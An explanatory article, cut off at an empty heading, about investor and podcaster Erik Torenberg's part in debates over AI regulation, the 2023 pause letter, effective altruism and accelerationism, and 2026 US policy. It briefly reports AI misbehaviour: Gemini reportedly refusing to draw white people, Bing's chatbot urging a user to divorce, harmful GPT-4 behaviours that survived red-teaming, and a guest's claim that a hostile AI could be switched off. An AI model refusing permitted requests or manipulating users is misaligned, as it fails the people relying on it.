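# Erik Torenberg on AI regulation, AI safety politics and technological optimism

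## Who is Erik Torenberg, and what part has he played in AI debates?

Erik Torenberg is an American technology investor and podcast host. Since April 2025 he has been a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a large Californian venture capital firm. He has taken part in the public debate over AI mostly as a host, bringing together people who disagree about how dangerous the technology is and what should be done about it, though he occasionally gives his own opinion.

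In the 2010s Torenberg was one of the first employees of Product Hunt, a website where people post new technology products and vote on them. *Erik Torenberg*, his profile page at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), credits him with founding three organisations before he joined the firm: Village Global, an early-stage venture firm; On Deck, which ran programmes for people about to start companies; and Turpentine, a podcast network that a16z acquired when it hired him. The page also lists early investments in Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, and Applied Intuition, which makes software for self-driving vehicles, among others, so he had money in the industry whose future he was debating.

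### Two podcasts

Torenberg's first regular venue for discussing AI was Moment of Zen, a weekly show on technology, business and culture that he co-hosted with two other technology founders, Dan Romero and Antonio García Martínez. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the firm Torenberg would later join, was the guest on *E1 w/ Marc Andreessen on SBF/FTX, Twitter, and Open AI/Chat GPT* (2022). A few weeks later, in *The AI moment, AI vs crypto*, the entrepreneur Nathan Labenz announced The Cognitive Revolution, a new podcast wholly about AI.

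Labenz had founded Waymark, which makes video-creation software, and had stepped down as its chief executive to study AI full time. He also spent months as a "red teamer" for OpenAI, trying to make GPT-4 misbehave before its release. The new podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, was Torenberg's idea. At the end of its second episode, *The Upside and Downside Case for AI*, Labenz thanked him for "suggesting this in the first place", and Torenberg in turn credited Labenz with the name. They were speaking in early 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT.

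Torenberg's model was Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast he listened to loyally. He praised its hosts for explaining the news and why it mattered. He also liked that they "host a number of debates", work through the different opinions in their field and track how those opinions change. Labenz wanted something slightly different, and his ideal guest was someone "already living in the future", meaning a person building products with the newest tools.

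The work divided roughly along those lines. Labenz did most of the explaining and interviewing on The Cognitive Revolution, while Torenberg asked him questions and read out the advertisements. Torenberg told listeners that he had invested in one advertiser, the AI advertising company Omneky. He also convened debates on Moment of Zen, some of which The Cognitive Revolution re-released. That show's standard introduction named him as co-host even when he took no part. In *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, for example, Labenz alone interviews Mowshowitz, a prolific writer on AI risk, so the episode is good evidence of what the two of them think but can't be used to establish Torenberg's views.

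### The camps

One group in Torenberg's debates is the effective altruism (EA) movement, which uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Its donors have funded much of the work on AI risk because they reason that a catastrophe that killed everyone would outweigh almost any other harm.

AI safety is work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Many effective altruists work in the field, but people can work in it without being effective altruists or disliking AI. Labenz complained that strident safety advocates called him a "hype man" while people on the other side called him a doomer, the usual insult for someone who expects AI to end in disaster.

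AI ethics deals with harms such as bias, discrimination and misinformation, many of which already occur. Its advocates often resent the attention given to hypothetical superintelligence. In *Effective obfuscation*, the technology critic Molly White argues that talk of superintelligence distracts from underpaid hidden labour, biased algorithms and artists' eroding rights. Torenberg treats this camp as separate from AI safety. So did Labenz, who regretted the rivalry between the two camps when he introduced the Mowshowitz interview.

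Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology, and above all AI, to advance as fast as possible. It became prominent online in 2022 and 2023, and its founders wrote on Twitter as Bayeslord and Beff Jezos. The name began as a joke about effective altruists. "We decided to troll them a bit", Jezos said in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of a live audio conversation with Andreessen. The two founders believed that competition and capitalism drive civilisation forward, and did not want to hand control of them to "a few hall monitors". Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) recounts that Forbes later revealed Jezos to be Guillaume Verdon, co-founder of the hardware company Extropic.

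It is unclear how large the movement ever was. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* names Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, among the prominent people it attracted, some of whom added "e/acc" to their online names. A later post, *what is up with e/acc*, asks whether there are many accelerationists at all and finds very few notable ones.

Technological optimism is a broader and older view. It holds that new technology does far more good than harm and that its supporters should defend it openly. Someone can hold this view and still want to slow the development of a particular technology. Andreessen presented a combative version in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, which The Retort AI Podcast's *Techno-optimism* described as a third outlook, opposed to both the safety and ethics communities.

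### The accelerationists meet a safety advocate

Torenberg had the e/acc founders on Moment of Zen early. *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023) came out on 11 March, about a week after the founders' conversation with Andreessen and nearly nine months before Forbes identified Jezos as Verdon. Bayeslord and Jezos argued for acceleration. Torenberg and Romero hosted, and Labenz was the participant with a public record of worrying about AI risk.

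The outline in the show notes covers more than two hours. It begins with the founders' case, including how e/acc differs from EA, why it works from the bottom up, and why "AI safety is the wrong frame". The pushback begins 56 minutes in, and the case for AI safety ten minutes after that. The discussion then moves to two historical comparisons. The first asks whether society will "botch" AI as it botched nuclear power, by which accelerationists usually mean that fear and regulation deprived the world of clean energy. The second asks whether people today are in the same position as the Neanderthals before modern humans arrived, which reflects safety advocates' basic worry that the arrival of a more capable species leads to the older one's disappearance.

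The last heading is a slogan, that doomerism has an "unpriced opportunity cost of upside". It means that people who warn about AI count the harms it might do but leave out the cures and wealth that delay would forgo. That is a fair complaint against anyone who assumes delay has no downside. But it does little to settle the debate by itself, because the two sides disagree about the size of the risk that delay is meant to reduce.

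None of the headings includes a speaker's name, and the notes attribute no opinion to Torenberg. The episode does show that he let the founders of a new movement speak at length and included a critic in the conversation.

### The argument over a six-month pause

Three weeks later, on 31 March, Torenberg convened a debate that shows more of his own role. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, had published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Torenberg brought together Labenz and two founders of AI companies, Anton Troynikov of Chroma and Flo Crivello of Lindy, to discuss the letter in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI open letter debate, pausers + what scares us*.

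Labenz supported the letter and the other two opposed it, for quite different reasons. Troynikov doubted that the danger was real. However hostile an AI was, he argued, it would still run in data centres that need electricity, cooling water and human maintenance, so people could switch it off. He was also suspicious of the letter's timing, since a freeze would benefit whichever company was ahead. And he argued that a voluntary pause would stop only the careful laboratories, while those that cared nothing for safety would carry on.

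Crivello thought the danger was great and put the risk of human extinction at perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. He opposed the pause because he expected it to do no good and possibly some harm. He said temporary measures tend to become permanent, citing American airport security. He also argued that chip makers would keep building during the pause, so when it ended, AI laboratories would immediately catch up to where they would have been without it. About ten minutes after giving his first estimate, he compared building advanced AI to Russian roulette with one bullet in 1,000 chambers, a 0.1 per cent risk per turn. The two estimates agree only if the world builds roughly fifty to a hundred such systems, but Crivello said he hoped the first would intervene to prevent the rest.

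Labenz answered from his months of testing. He had reported harmful behaviours to OpenAI, and the same prompts still triggered them in the released model. He also described a result from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. Researchers had told models about a bet with excellent odds that happened to lose, and asked whether taking it had been right. Larger models had been doing worse on this question than smaller ones, until GPT-4 got it right every time. Labenz argued that a company can therefore forecast the next model's average performance quite well and still not know which particular abilities it will have. He challenged Crivello by saying that anyone who believes in a 5 to 10 per cent chance of catastrophe ought to agree to a six-month delay.

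The disagreement was mainly about whether a six-month pause would really end after six months. Asked what he would do if he ran one of the laboratories, Labenz said he might well decide to wait again when the time was up, and that this was possibly his "most likely expectation". Crivello feared exactly that, but he conceded that he would take a request for a pause more seriously if a safety team came to him with a plan for using the time, and Troynikov agreed. No leading laboratory adopted the letter's proposal.

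### Hosting a view and holding it

Torenberg spoke throughout that debate, and much of what he said sounds like opposition to the pause, but some of it may not reflect his own opinions.

When Labenz cited "radical uncertainty" about what was coming, Torenberg replied that everyone was uncertain and asked, "where is the burden of proof?" He wanted to know whether the default should be to do nothing, to block everything or to keep going. It was probably the best question of the evening, and it didn't commit him to an answer.

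A little earlier he had told Labenz that pausing carried an "asymmetric downside", because there was little to gain in six months and a good deal to lose if the pause dragged on or an adversary caught up. He was summarizing the views of two guests, Crivello and Troynikov, rather than stating his own position. He introduced the remark as a way of framing what he was hearing from them, and ended by asking Labenz where he differed.

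His own statements were short. After Crivello's remark about airport security, Torenberg volunteered a saying, which no guest had used, about a person who has a problem and asks the government to step in: "Now I have 2 problems." At the close he joked that Labenz, who had been on the red team, was now advocating government control. Labenz protested that he wanted a voluntary pause without state involvement. Torenberg answered, "That would be preferable if there's going to be a pause." This was his clearest statement of a preference that evening. If there is a pause, he would rather companies restrain themselves than have governments restrain them, but he did not say that anyone should pause. The joke was unfair to Labenz, but the letter did ask governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories failed to agree on one.

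Torenberg sometimes combines his own views with a restatement of someone else's in the same sentence. When Troynikov questioned the letter's timing, Torenberg first said in his own voice that "Regulation is often beneficial to incumbents", then restated the suspicion about the letter's backers as Troynikov's. He repeats the general claim in his later arguments about regulation.

Torenberg's questions as a host may also hint at his views. In the second episode of The Cognitive Revolution, he remarked that listeners hear plenty from doomers and little about the opposite outlook, then asked Labenz to respond to a criticism from the investor Peter Thiel. According to Torenberg, Thiel complained that people in AI had once felt a duty to build the technology but had become fearful and passive, as had society at large. Labenz agreed about society but not about AI, and pointed out that Sam Altman,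 the head of OpenAI, was moving fast. Torenberg accepted that exception but said the criticism still applied to Facebook and Google, which had "such a big head start". He probably had some sympathy with Thiel's criticism, since he pursued it after Labenz had answered, but this is an inference and weaker evidence than his remark about two problems.

His choice of guests is even weaker evidence. Three days after the Forbes story, Moment of Zen released an episode with Beff Jezos about his unmasking. In *Bayeslord and Nadia Asparouhova on Effective Accelerationism* (2024), a February episode of Upstream, another of his interview shows, Torenberg discussed the movement's future and the risks of AI with Bayeslord and Asparouhova, a writer. The accelerationists clearly interested him, but over the same period he was co-hosting a podcast with Labenz, who had backed the pause, so his invitations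 alone don't show which side he took. Episodes without a guest are more useful, such as The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Discourse Deranged*, in which he and Labenz discuss regulation and some venture investors' promises of responsible conduct.

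## Why is he wary of AI regulation, and what does he propose instead?

In that episode, recorded with Labenz in November 2023, Torenberg explained at length the case against regulating AI. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI a few weeks earlier, and a group of investors had just promised to develop the technology responsibly. Labenz wanted to defend the investors. Torenberg mostly explained why so many of his friends were angry with them, but he also gave his own views.

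### Five promises and the reaction to them

The promises came from Responsible Innovation Labs, a non-profit co-founded by Hemant Taneja, who runs the venture firm General Catalyst. Axios (2023) reported that 35 investors had signed by the launch in San Francisco on 14 November, which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo attended. Taneja said that more than 15 companies had signed as well. They made five commitments:

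- a general commitment to responsible AI, including internal governance
- appropriate transparency and documentation
- forecasting of risks and benefits
- auditing and testing
- feedback cycles and ongoing improvements

Nobody had the power to enforce the commitments. According to Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023), venture firms would consider them when vetting a start-up and encourage the companies they backed to do the same, but venture firms rarely control those companies. Labenz thought the list was common sense. He recalled that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had told a user to divorce his wife, and said a little more testing before release was not a crazy idea. But he hadn't signed, because he dislikes swearing oaths and then having to defend every clause.

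Other technologists objected to Taneja's approach. Marc Andreessen posted "Absolutely not", according to Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023). The investor Balaji Srinivasan said he liked Taneja but rejected his "philosophy of capitulation", and vowed to fight government control over computing power. The newsletter Ben's Bites, in *Responsible Innovation Lab*, repeated a joke that founders now had a list of investors to avoid. It also complained, more usefully, that the definitions were vague.

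"Capitulation" was an odd word for what Taneja had written. He argued that the executive order mostly imposed reporting requirements, that it might grow into rules that slowed innovation, and that working with Washington was the way to prevent this. MeriTalk reported that he told an audience he cared less about regulating technology than about governance, self-regulation and trust.

### The fear of a wedge

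Labenz asked Torenberg to set out the critics' concerns, so much of what Torenberg said next reported other people's views. He said the critics saw the commitments as a "Trojan horse or a wedge". In their view, a voluntary standard first gives some body a reputation for knowing what responsible AI is. That body then acquires legal power and ends up deciding who may innovate. He borrowed an example from Andreessen, who likes to imagine a 1990s in which anyone starting a website first had to register with a governing body.

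Labenz answered that nobody had set up such a body. The executive order applied to companies training models with about ten times the computing power of GPT-4, perhaps five to ten of them in the following year, and he said they only had to tell the government what they were doing. This slightly understated the requirements, since companies also had to share safety test results, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, though it notes that the order otherwise relied heavily on voluntary commitments. Reporting is still a much weaker requirement than licensing. Labenz also rejected a version of the database argument, which he attributed to the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky. He said a database is an inert tool, while AI systems were beginning to plan and use other tools.

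The critics had some evidence for the sequence they feared. A senior Commerce Department official told Axios in September that voluntary commitments could serve as "a bridge to regulation". In the same article, Axios also reported that some investors hoped the commitments would head off government regulation. The two groups supporting the document wanted opposite outcomes, and its text could not determine which would happen. Many voluntary standards never become licensing requirements. For example, engineers' associations publish the internet's technical standards, but nobody needs their permission to open a website.

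Torenberg's next example was social media. He said the critics had watched its founders be contrite, apologetic and naive, and that regulators had then "absolutely dominated" them over censorship. In this account, the founders lost the moral argument because they were reasonable and their enemies weren't. Torenberg attributed the lesson to the critics but told the story as fact, so he probably believed it. Labenz claimed no expertise on social media and said only that AI would be more disruptive and provoke a harsher response. He didn't address whether the apologies had made things worse. A stronger objection is that American law on platforms' liability for their users' posts barely changed in that period, and no federal agency gained the power to license a social network. The companies did lose a good deal of public standing, which matters but isn't the loss the wedge argument predicts.

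He then brought up "Baptists and bootleggers", a phrase the economist Bruce Yandle coined in 1983 to explain laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers liked them because they sold more when the shops were shut. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws. Torenberg used the phrase to divide supporters of AI regulation into people acting in good faith, people seeking regulatory capture (rules bent to protect established firms), and people who think capitalism is evil. As evidence of a hidden political agenda, he mentioned a call for the responsible AI community to support Palestine, then admitted that this was a distraction.

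Yandle's phrase helps explain how a rule passes, but it can't show that the rule is bad, since the Baptists may be right about drink. It is also hard to find the bootleggers behind Taneja's commitments, because investors in start-ups would gain little from rules that crushed start-ups. Gaurab Bansal, who ran Responsible Innovation Labs, told Axios that his group had written its own approach to responsible AI because the existing ones suited large companies and weren't practical for small ones. The most likely private motive was marketing. Axios observed in December that everyone in the quarrel, Andreessen as much as Taneja, was a venture capitalist advertising his values to founders.

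Torenberg said moderates "always lose" because extremists hold them to principles, such as free speech and good faith, that the extremists don't follow themselves. This was partly why the critics of regulation were trying to match the extremism of its supporters, and why they refused to make any concessions. Labenz replied that it is only a war if everybody involved thinks it is, but one side can start a fight without the other's consent. Torenberg's rule, however, gives no way to tell an extremist from a moderate who disagrees. The first person to suffer from it here was Taneja, an investor whom Torenberg liked and who wanted to avoid heavy regulation.

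### The lives nobody sees

Torenberg spoke more directly for himself about how people judge new technology. If a self-driving car kills someone, he said, people can see the victim and demand a ban, but nobody can identify the people who are alive because the car drove more safely than a person would have. He saw the same bias at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale in the United States. People harmed by a dangerous drug the agency approved can be identified, but those who die waiting for a good drug it delayed usually can't. Torenberg therefore thought that anyone calling for "responsible" self-driving cars should keep repeating how many lives the cars would save, or the phrase would help people who wanted to get rid of them.

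He said the same hostility to innovation had driven Andreessen to write his manifesto a month earlier. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that markets work better than central planning because knowledge of what people need is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, and no planner can collect it. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 per cent of its value and the rest goes to society. If so, most of the loss from any delay falls on the public. Andreessen then goes much further, writing that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and that preventable deaths of this kind are "a form of murder".

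404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* also quotes Andreessen's list of the names under which he believes a campaign against technology has operated for 60 years, including "social responsibility", "tech ethics" and "risk management". Anyone who accepted this list would have been inclined to dislike Taneja's commitments before reading them. Fortune (2023) found only one mention of regulation in the manifesto, "regulatory capture", which Andreessen names as an enemy alongside monopolies and cartels. 404 Media objected that governments and users should also have a say in how companies deploy a technology, and that leaving the decision to markets favours venture capitalists like Andreessen. Torenberg's version was milder, in that he never called delay murder and wanted optimists to persuade the public.

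Labenz had supplied good evidence for him at the start of the episode by reading out a study by Waymo, the self-driving car company, and the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo's cars had driven 3.8 million miles with nobody at the wheel and caused no injury claims. Human drivers would have caused about four, at their usual rate of 1.11 per million miles. Claims for property damage ran at less than a quarter of the human rate. The study was too small to measure deaths, since American roads have roughly one for every 80 million miles driven. Even so, Labenz wanted the cars on the road, and wanted patients to have AI second opinions straight away.

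But he also said that a self-driving company would be out of business "in two seconds" if it responded to a fatal crash by announcing that it had no standards and that some people were going to die. The unseen lives are a good reason to accept a technology whose harms people can count and compare with the alternative, as they can with cars. They are a weaker reason to accept the most powerful AI models, because some of the feared harms have no track record and might leave no chance to correct the mistake.

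Labenz ended by asking why anyone who saw nothing to worry about in AI would object to working under product liability, the law that lets injured people sue the makers and sellers of a product. He suspected that concern about liability was a motive for the hostility. Courts ask whether a manufacturer took the care that experts in similar products would consider reasonable, so a published list of good practices might help define what an AI company owed its customers. Torenberg didn't answer the challenge, though he offered to invite the critics on to the show. One possible answer is that a company can believe its product is safe and still fear the cost of lawsuits it would win. Liability also has limits as a safety measure, since compensation comes after the harm and no company could pay for a large enough disaster.

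### What he would do instead

Torenberg said, "I support self regulation," and agreed with Taneja's main argument that it could prevent "ham handed" rules. He thought the best response from effective accelerationists would be to publish their own standards and show that the industry had things under control. He also conceded that their reliance on "vibes" over concrete arguments was failing to reassure people who might otherwise support them.

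Torenberg's disagreement with Taneja was largely about tone and who should speak for the industry. He said the accelerationists considered Taneja "too European", too much like the EU and too negative about technology, and that he sympathised with their view on this issue.

He wanted opponents of regulation to base their case on the history of social media, nuclear power and the FDA, and on public choice theory. This branch of economics, associated mainly with James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, assumes that voters, politicians and officials pursue their own interests much as buyers and sellers do. Suppose a rule costs 100 million people a dollar each and gives ten companies $10 million each. Each company has reason to hire lobbyists, but hardly anyone will spend time fighting over a dollar. The rule may well pass even if it does no good, and the officials who administer it then have jobs and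 budgets that depend on keeping it. Regulatory capture is one result the theory predicts.

Torenberg suggested that advocates admit every option was frightening and then argue that regulating too much is more dangerous than regulating too little. He was drafting a speech for other people, but he plainly found the argument persuasive. The theory causes trouble for his own proposal, because companies that write their own standards are self-interested too and will be tempted to choose ones they already meet. He didn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke its word. The FDA's history also gives Labenz some support, because strict rules twice followed a visible failure by drug makers. Congress gave the agency power over new drugs in 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed about 100 people, and strengthened that power in 1962, after the drug thalidomide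 had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies.

### Two forecasts and what came after

The critics, with whom Torenberg sympathized, expected voluntary standards to lead to a body that licenses innovation. Labenz instead expected heavy-handed regulation to come as a reaction to an industry that couldn't "even pay lip service to protecting the public".

Neither came true for more than two years. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, as PPC Land notes, so the reporting duty ended and did not become a licensing requirement. The industry also went unpunished for its hostility to regulation. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that in 2025 and early 2026 the administration stayed out of the industry's way and tried to stop the states from regulating it. In March 2026 the White House was still proposing to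 create no new regulatory bodies, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

Then Anthropic and OpenAI produced models powerful enough to alarm officials. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit their most advanced systems for voluntary national security checks before release, which Newsday reported could last up to a month. Before the order took effect, the White House used export controls to block two Anthropic models, and later that month it pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved. These restrictions were temporary, but they went far beyond anything in Biden's order. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives at leading AI companies told Politico the improvised system was more damaging than anything Biden had proposed.

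These events support Labenz in one respect. Saif Khan, who had advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks and so had neither prepared nor hired experts, which left them with an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models. Khan was defending his former employer's record, but his explanation fits the order of events. Labenz was wrong about the cause of the crackdown, however. He expected it to come from public anger at a careless industry, but officials acted on what the models could do. They also acted first against Anthropic, which he had praised in the same episode as his forecast for leading a "race to the top" on safety, so showing that you take safety seriously evidently doesn't guarantee lenient treatment.

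The critics' best evidence is how quickly the voluntary review stopped being optional in practice. By August, Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that executives thought it risky to skip. A White House official had told CNBC, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the White House did not approve private companies' releases. But the administration kept the review framework confidential, and in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked the president to publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. This is close to the outcome Torenberg described, but nothing suggests that Taneja's commitments led to it. The administration that built this system had abolished the earlier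 one and did not base the new one on the investors' document.

The framework also did not fit a simple theory of capture, in which regulation burdens start-ups to protect established companies. Ramkumar reported that it would mostly affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that it exempted American open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nvidia makes such models, so a public choice theorist might ask who requested the exemption.

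The White House accord of 29 September 2026 supports neither forecast. The vice president presented it as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. In December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January date. The pledges remain voluntary, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Taneja's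 2023 list included both internal governance and auditing. The accord resembles the self-regulation that Torenberg said he supported, except that the government initiated it and the companies already faced a review they hardly dared refuse.

Congress may yet create the kind of licensing body the critics warned about. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act comes with the licensing requirement the critics had in mind, since every advanced model would need approval before release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford regard it as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.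 Labenz's proposal was similar, but he offered ordinary liability law as a test of the industry's confidence, whereas the bill would add liability to government testing and safety standards. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Its original version varied companies' duties with their size and concentrated on the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

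Recent polling gives some support to the premise of Labenz's forecast, that the public in both parties wanted government action. Hashim and colleagues report that a poll by their own publication, Transformer, found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown in AI. The poll doesn't show that the industry's hostility to regulation caused the unease, and people can want AI to slow down without wanting a licensing body. But the poll suggests Torenberg was right to tell his friends that they were failing to reassure people.

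## Why did he want effective altruists and accelerationists to join forces?

By the spring of 2024, Torenberg was proposing that accelerationists make peace with effective altruists, whom they had mocked in naming their movement, and join them in fighting AI ethics advocates.

### An argument on Bankless

The proposal grew out of a debate on Bankless, the cryptocurrency podcast on which he had modelled The Cognitive Revolution. In the episode notes for 24 April, Bankless (2024) described his opponent, the crypto investor Haseeb Qureshi, as someone who "tends toward" EA and so favours more caution and more regulation of AI. Torenberg, the notes said, tended toward e/acc, with its faster progress and lighter touch. The wording was the hosts' own, but he was evidently content with the role, since his own show re-released the episode as Moment of Zen's *Should We Accelerate or Decelerate Tech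 Progress?*

The chapter "Erik's Case For E/Acc" lasts less than four minutes. The participants spent twelve minutes on whether the quarrel mattered much outside their own circle, and eleven on extinction. Other chapter headings, on EA's party loyalties, the "synergy" between the two movements, and AI ethics versus AI safety, match the essay he published within days.

In *Reconciling Effective Altruism and E/acc*, Torenberg called his argument "speculative, not my area of expertise", which is a reason not to hold him to every detail. But he was confident enough about the conclusion to subtitle the essay "Uniting against the AI ethics tribe".

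### Good at charity, bad at gambling

He began with EA's bad reputation, which he blamed on two events. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the crypto exchange FTX and one of EA's main donors, had gone to prison for fraud. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which included people with links to EA, had dismissed Sam Altman, who returned within days.

Torenberg nevertheless thought EA had been right about charity. He said most giving is emotional and achieves little, whereas effective altruists look for where a dollar saves the most lives. He credited them with saving 200,000 people, sparing hundreds of millions of animals from torture and preventing future pandemics, though nobody can yet measure their effect on pandemics.

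He starts to object when effective altruists apply the same arithmetic to the whole future of humanity. His main example is a bet that the economist Tyler Cowen put to Bankman-Fried, with a 51 per cent chance of producing a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying the only one. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives an expected value of 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02 Earths, slightly more than the one Earth you keep by refusing. Bankman-Fried said he would take the bet and keep taking it. If every win doubles the number of Earths, ten bets have an expected value of about 1.22 Earths, but the chance that anyone is still alive is 0.51¹⁰, or roughly one in 840.

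Torenberg believes that Bankman-Fried ran FTX on the same principle. The example is a good argument against maximising expected value without limit, but it's awkward for an accelerationist, because safety advocates accuse the AI laboratories of making the same bet, risking everybody's life for a wonderful future. Anyone who would turn down Cowen's gamble has some reason to be careful with AI too.

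He also borrowed a point from Antonio García Martínez, his co-host on Moment of Zen. García Martínez argued that someone could use a spreadsheet to justify killing newborns for their organs unless they first entered a "moral infinity", such as a human right, that no amount of benefit can outweigh.

Torenberg also argued that nobody can plan innovation centrally, any more than an economy. He drew on the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen's observation that an effective altruist in the 1660s would have seen no reason to fund Isaac Newton, an alchemist and theologian with no project that an outsider could assess. Newton is a hard case for effective altruism, but he was an exception, and a fund that backed every odd scholar of his time would have paid for a lot of failed alchemy.

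Torenberg defended giving close to home by arguing that parents can see whether their child is happy, while a distant donor can't see whether a bed net helped. Bed nets are a bad example, because researchers have run randomised trials of them against malaria and found that fewer children died where families had them. A donor probably knows more about what a net does than about what a gift to the local university does.

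His last objection was to impartiality, the principle that a stranger's life, or a future person's, counts as much as a neighbour's. Cowen had asked the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of EA, whether he would fight invading aliens or first calculate whether they would enjoy the Earth's resources more than humans do. Cowen also raised Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", that if only total welfare matters, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than 200 billion people who all live as richly as Goethe. Cowen answered that people can't help being partial to recognisably human lives, and Torenberg agreed.

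That answer also counts against e/acc. In an early statement of its principles, the movement professed no special loyalty to biological life, and some of its supporters would accept machines as humanity's successors. The Bankless episode has a seven-minute chapter on e/acc's problem with humanism, but Torenberg's essay doesn't mention the problem.

### Ninety-five per cent agreement

After this criticism, Torenberg claimed that the two movements agree on "almost everything". Effective altruists like self-driving cars, nuclear power and research into extending life, and critics had spent a decade accusing them of believing technology could solve any problem. He thought the important disagreement was about AI safety, which he put at 5 per cent of the total.

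Torenberg also described EA as a Democratic movement in practice, because he could find no effective altruist who openly supported Donald Trump. He saw e/acc as implicitly right-wing, a way for people in technology to signal conservative views without associating themselves with Trump or his voters. That leaning became more open in July, when Marc Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump. Torenberg said the two groups also react differently to insults: effective altruists respond with polite debate, while accelerationists reply with an obscenity and get back to building.

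He was right that the movements resemble each other. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* lists assumptions that Andreessen shares with people who want to delay AI, including that AI is one of the technologies that will decide the future and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. It compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. But Republicans and Democrats still fight over who governs. Torenberg's percentage counts topics, which gives nuclear power the same weight as extinction. If both groups think AI may decide the fate of the species, their disagreement about it is far more than 5 per cent of what matters to them.

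### What each side would gain

Torenberg thought both groups were vulnerable on their own. Effective altruists needed someone to defend them because they were "not up for a fight". He thought accelerationists needed effective altruists for self-criticism and self-regulation until somebody works out alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. This was a significant concession, because it implies that alignment is unsolved and that accelerationists are badly placed to police themselves.

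The predators were AI ethics advocates. He blamed their influence for Google's Gemini recently refusing to draw white people and for ChatGPT's reluctance to praise Trump. More importantly, he believed the regulators most likely to stifle AI found worries about bias and misinformation easier to appreciate than worries about superintelligence. Effective altruists who lobbied for regulation would therefore get a law written for someone else's purposes. He called EA the Baptists and AI ethics the bootleggers, but the analogy fits loosely at best, since he didn't say what AI ethics advocates would gain beyond a law they sincerely want.

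So he proposed a truce in which the two camps would publicly agree on the 95 per cent and denounce concerns such as bias that might "prematurely strangle AI development", while arguing about the remaining 5 per cent in private.

Torenberg offered the alliance to safety researchers who expect to solve alignment and want development to continue, "the people working at Open AI, Anthropic, and the like", who are a small part of EA. He excluded anyone who really wanted a pause, because they would be happy to see AI stopped for the wrong reasons. That would have ruled out Nathan Labenz, at least on the position he took in the 2023 pause debate.

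### Buterin's version

Torenberg thought a combination of the two outlooks already existed. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had proposed "d/acc" in late 2023. The "d" stands mainly for defensive, but also for decentralised, democratic and differential. Torenberg called it "basically a fusion" that took decentralisation from e/acc and a serious view of AI safety from EA.

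In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin argues that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed. He thinks society should speed up the development of inventions that protect people from harm by others, such as vaccines and secure software. He doubts that markets will do this unaided, because "maximize profit" won't automatically lead to the best directions. Accelerationists who trust competition to sort good technology from bad would have to give up much of that trust to accept his argument.

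Many effective altruists liked the idea. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that came out of EA, said he particularly liked the essay, and the show pointed listeners to "def/acc", a start-up programme named after it. This is the best evidence for Torenberg's view that the camps could work together. For example, people who fear engineered viruses and people who want to build things can both start companies that make better air filters.

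Buterin, however, criticized both sides rather than offering a midpoint. Unchained reported that he objected to plans that give a small group of people "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that they use it wisely. The same objection would apply if a few insiders settled the question of alignment in private, behind a show of agreement. D/acc also didn't end the dispute. In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), Buterin and the e/acc founder Guillaume Verdon were still publicly debating whether anyone can or should steer AI progress.

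### The people left out

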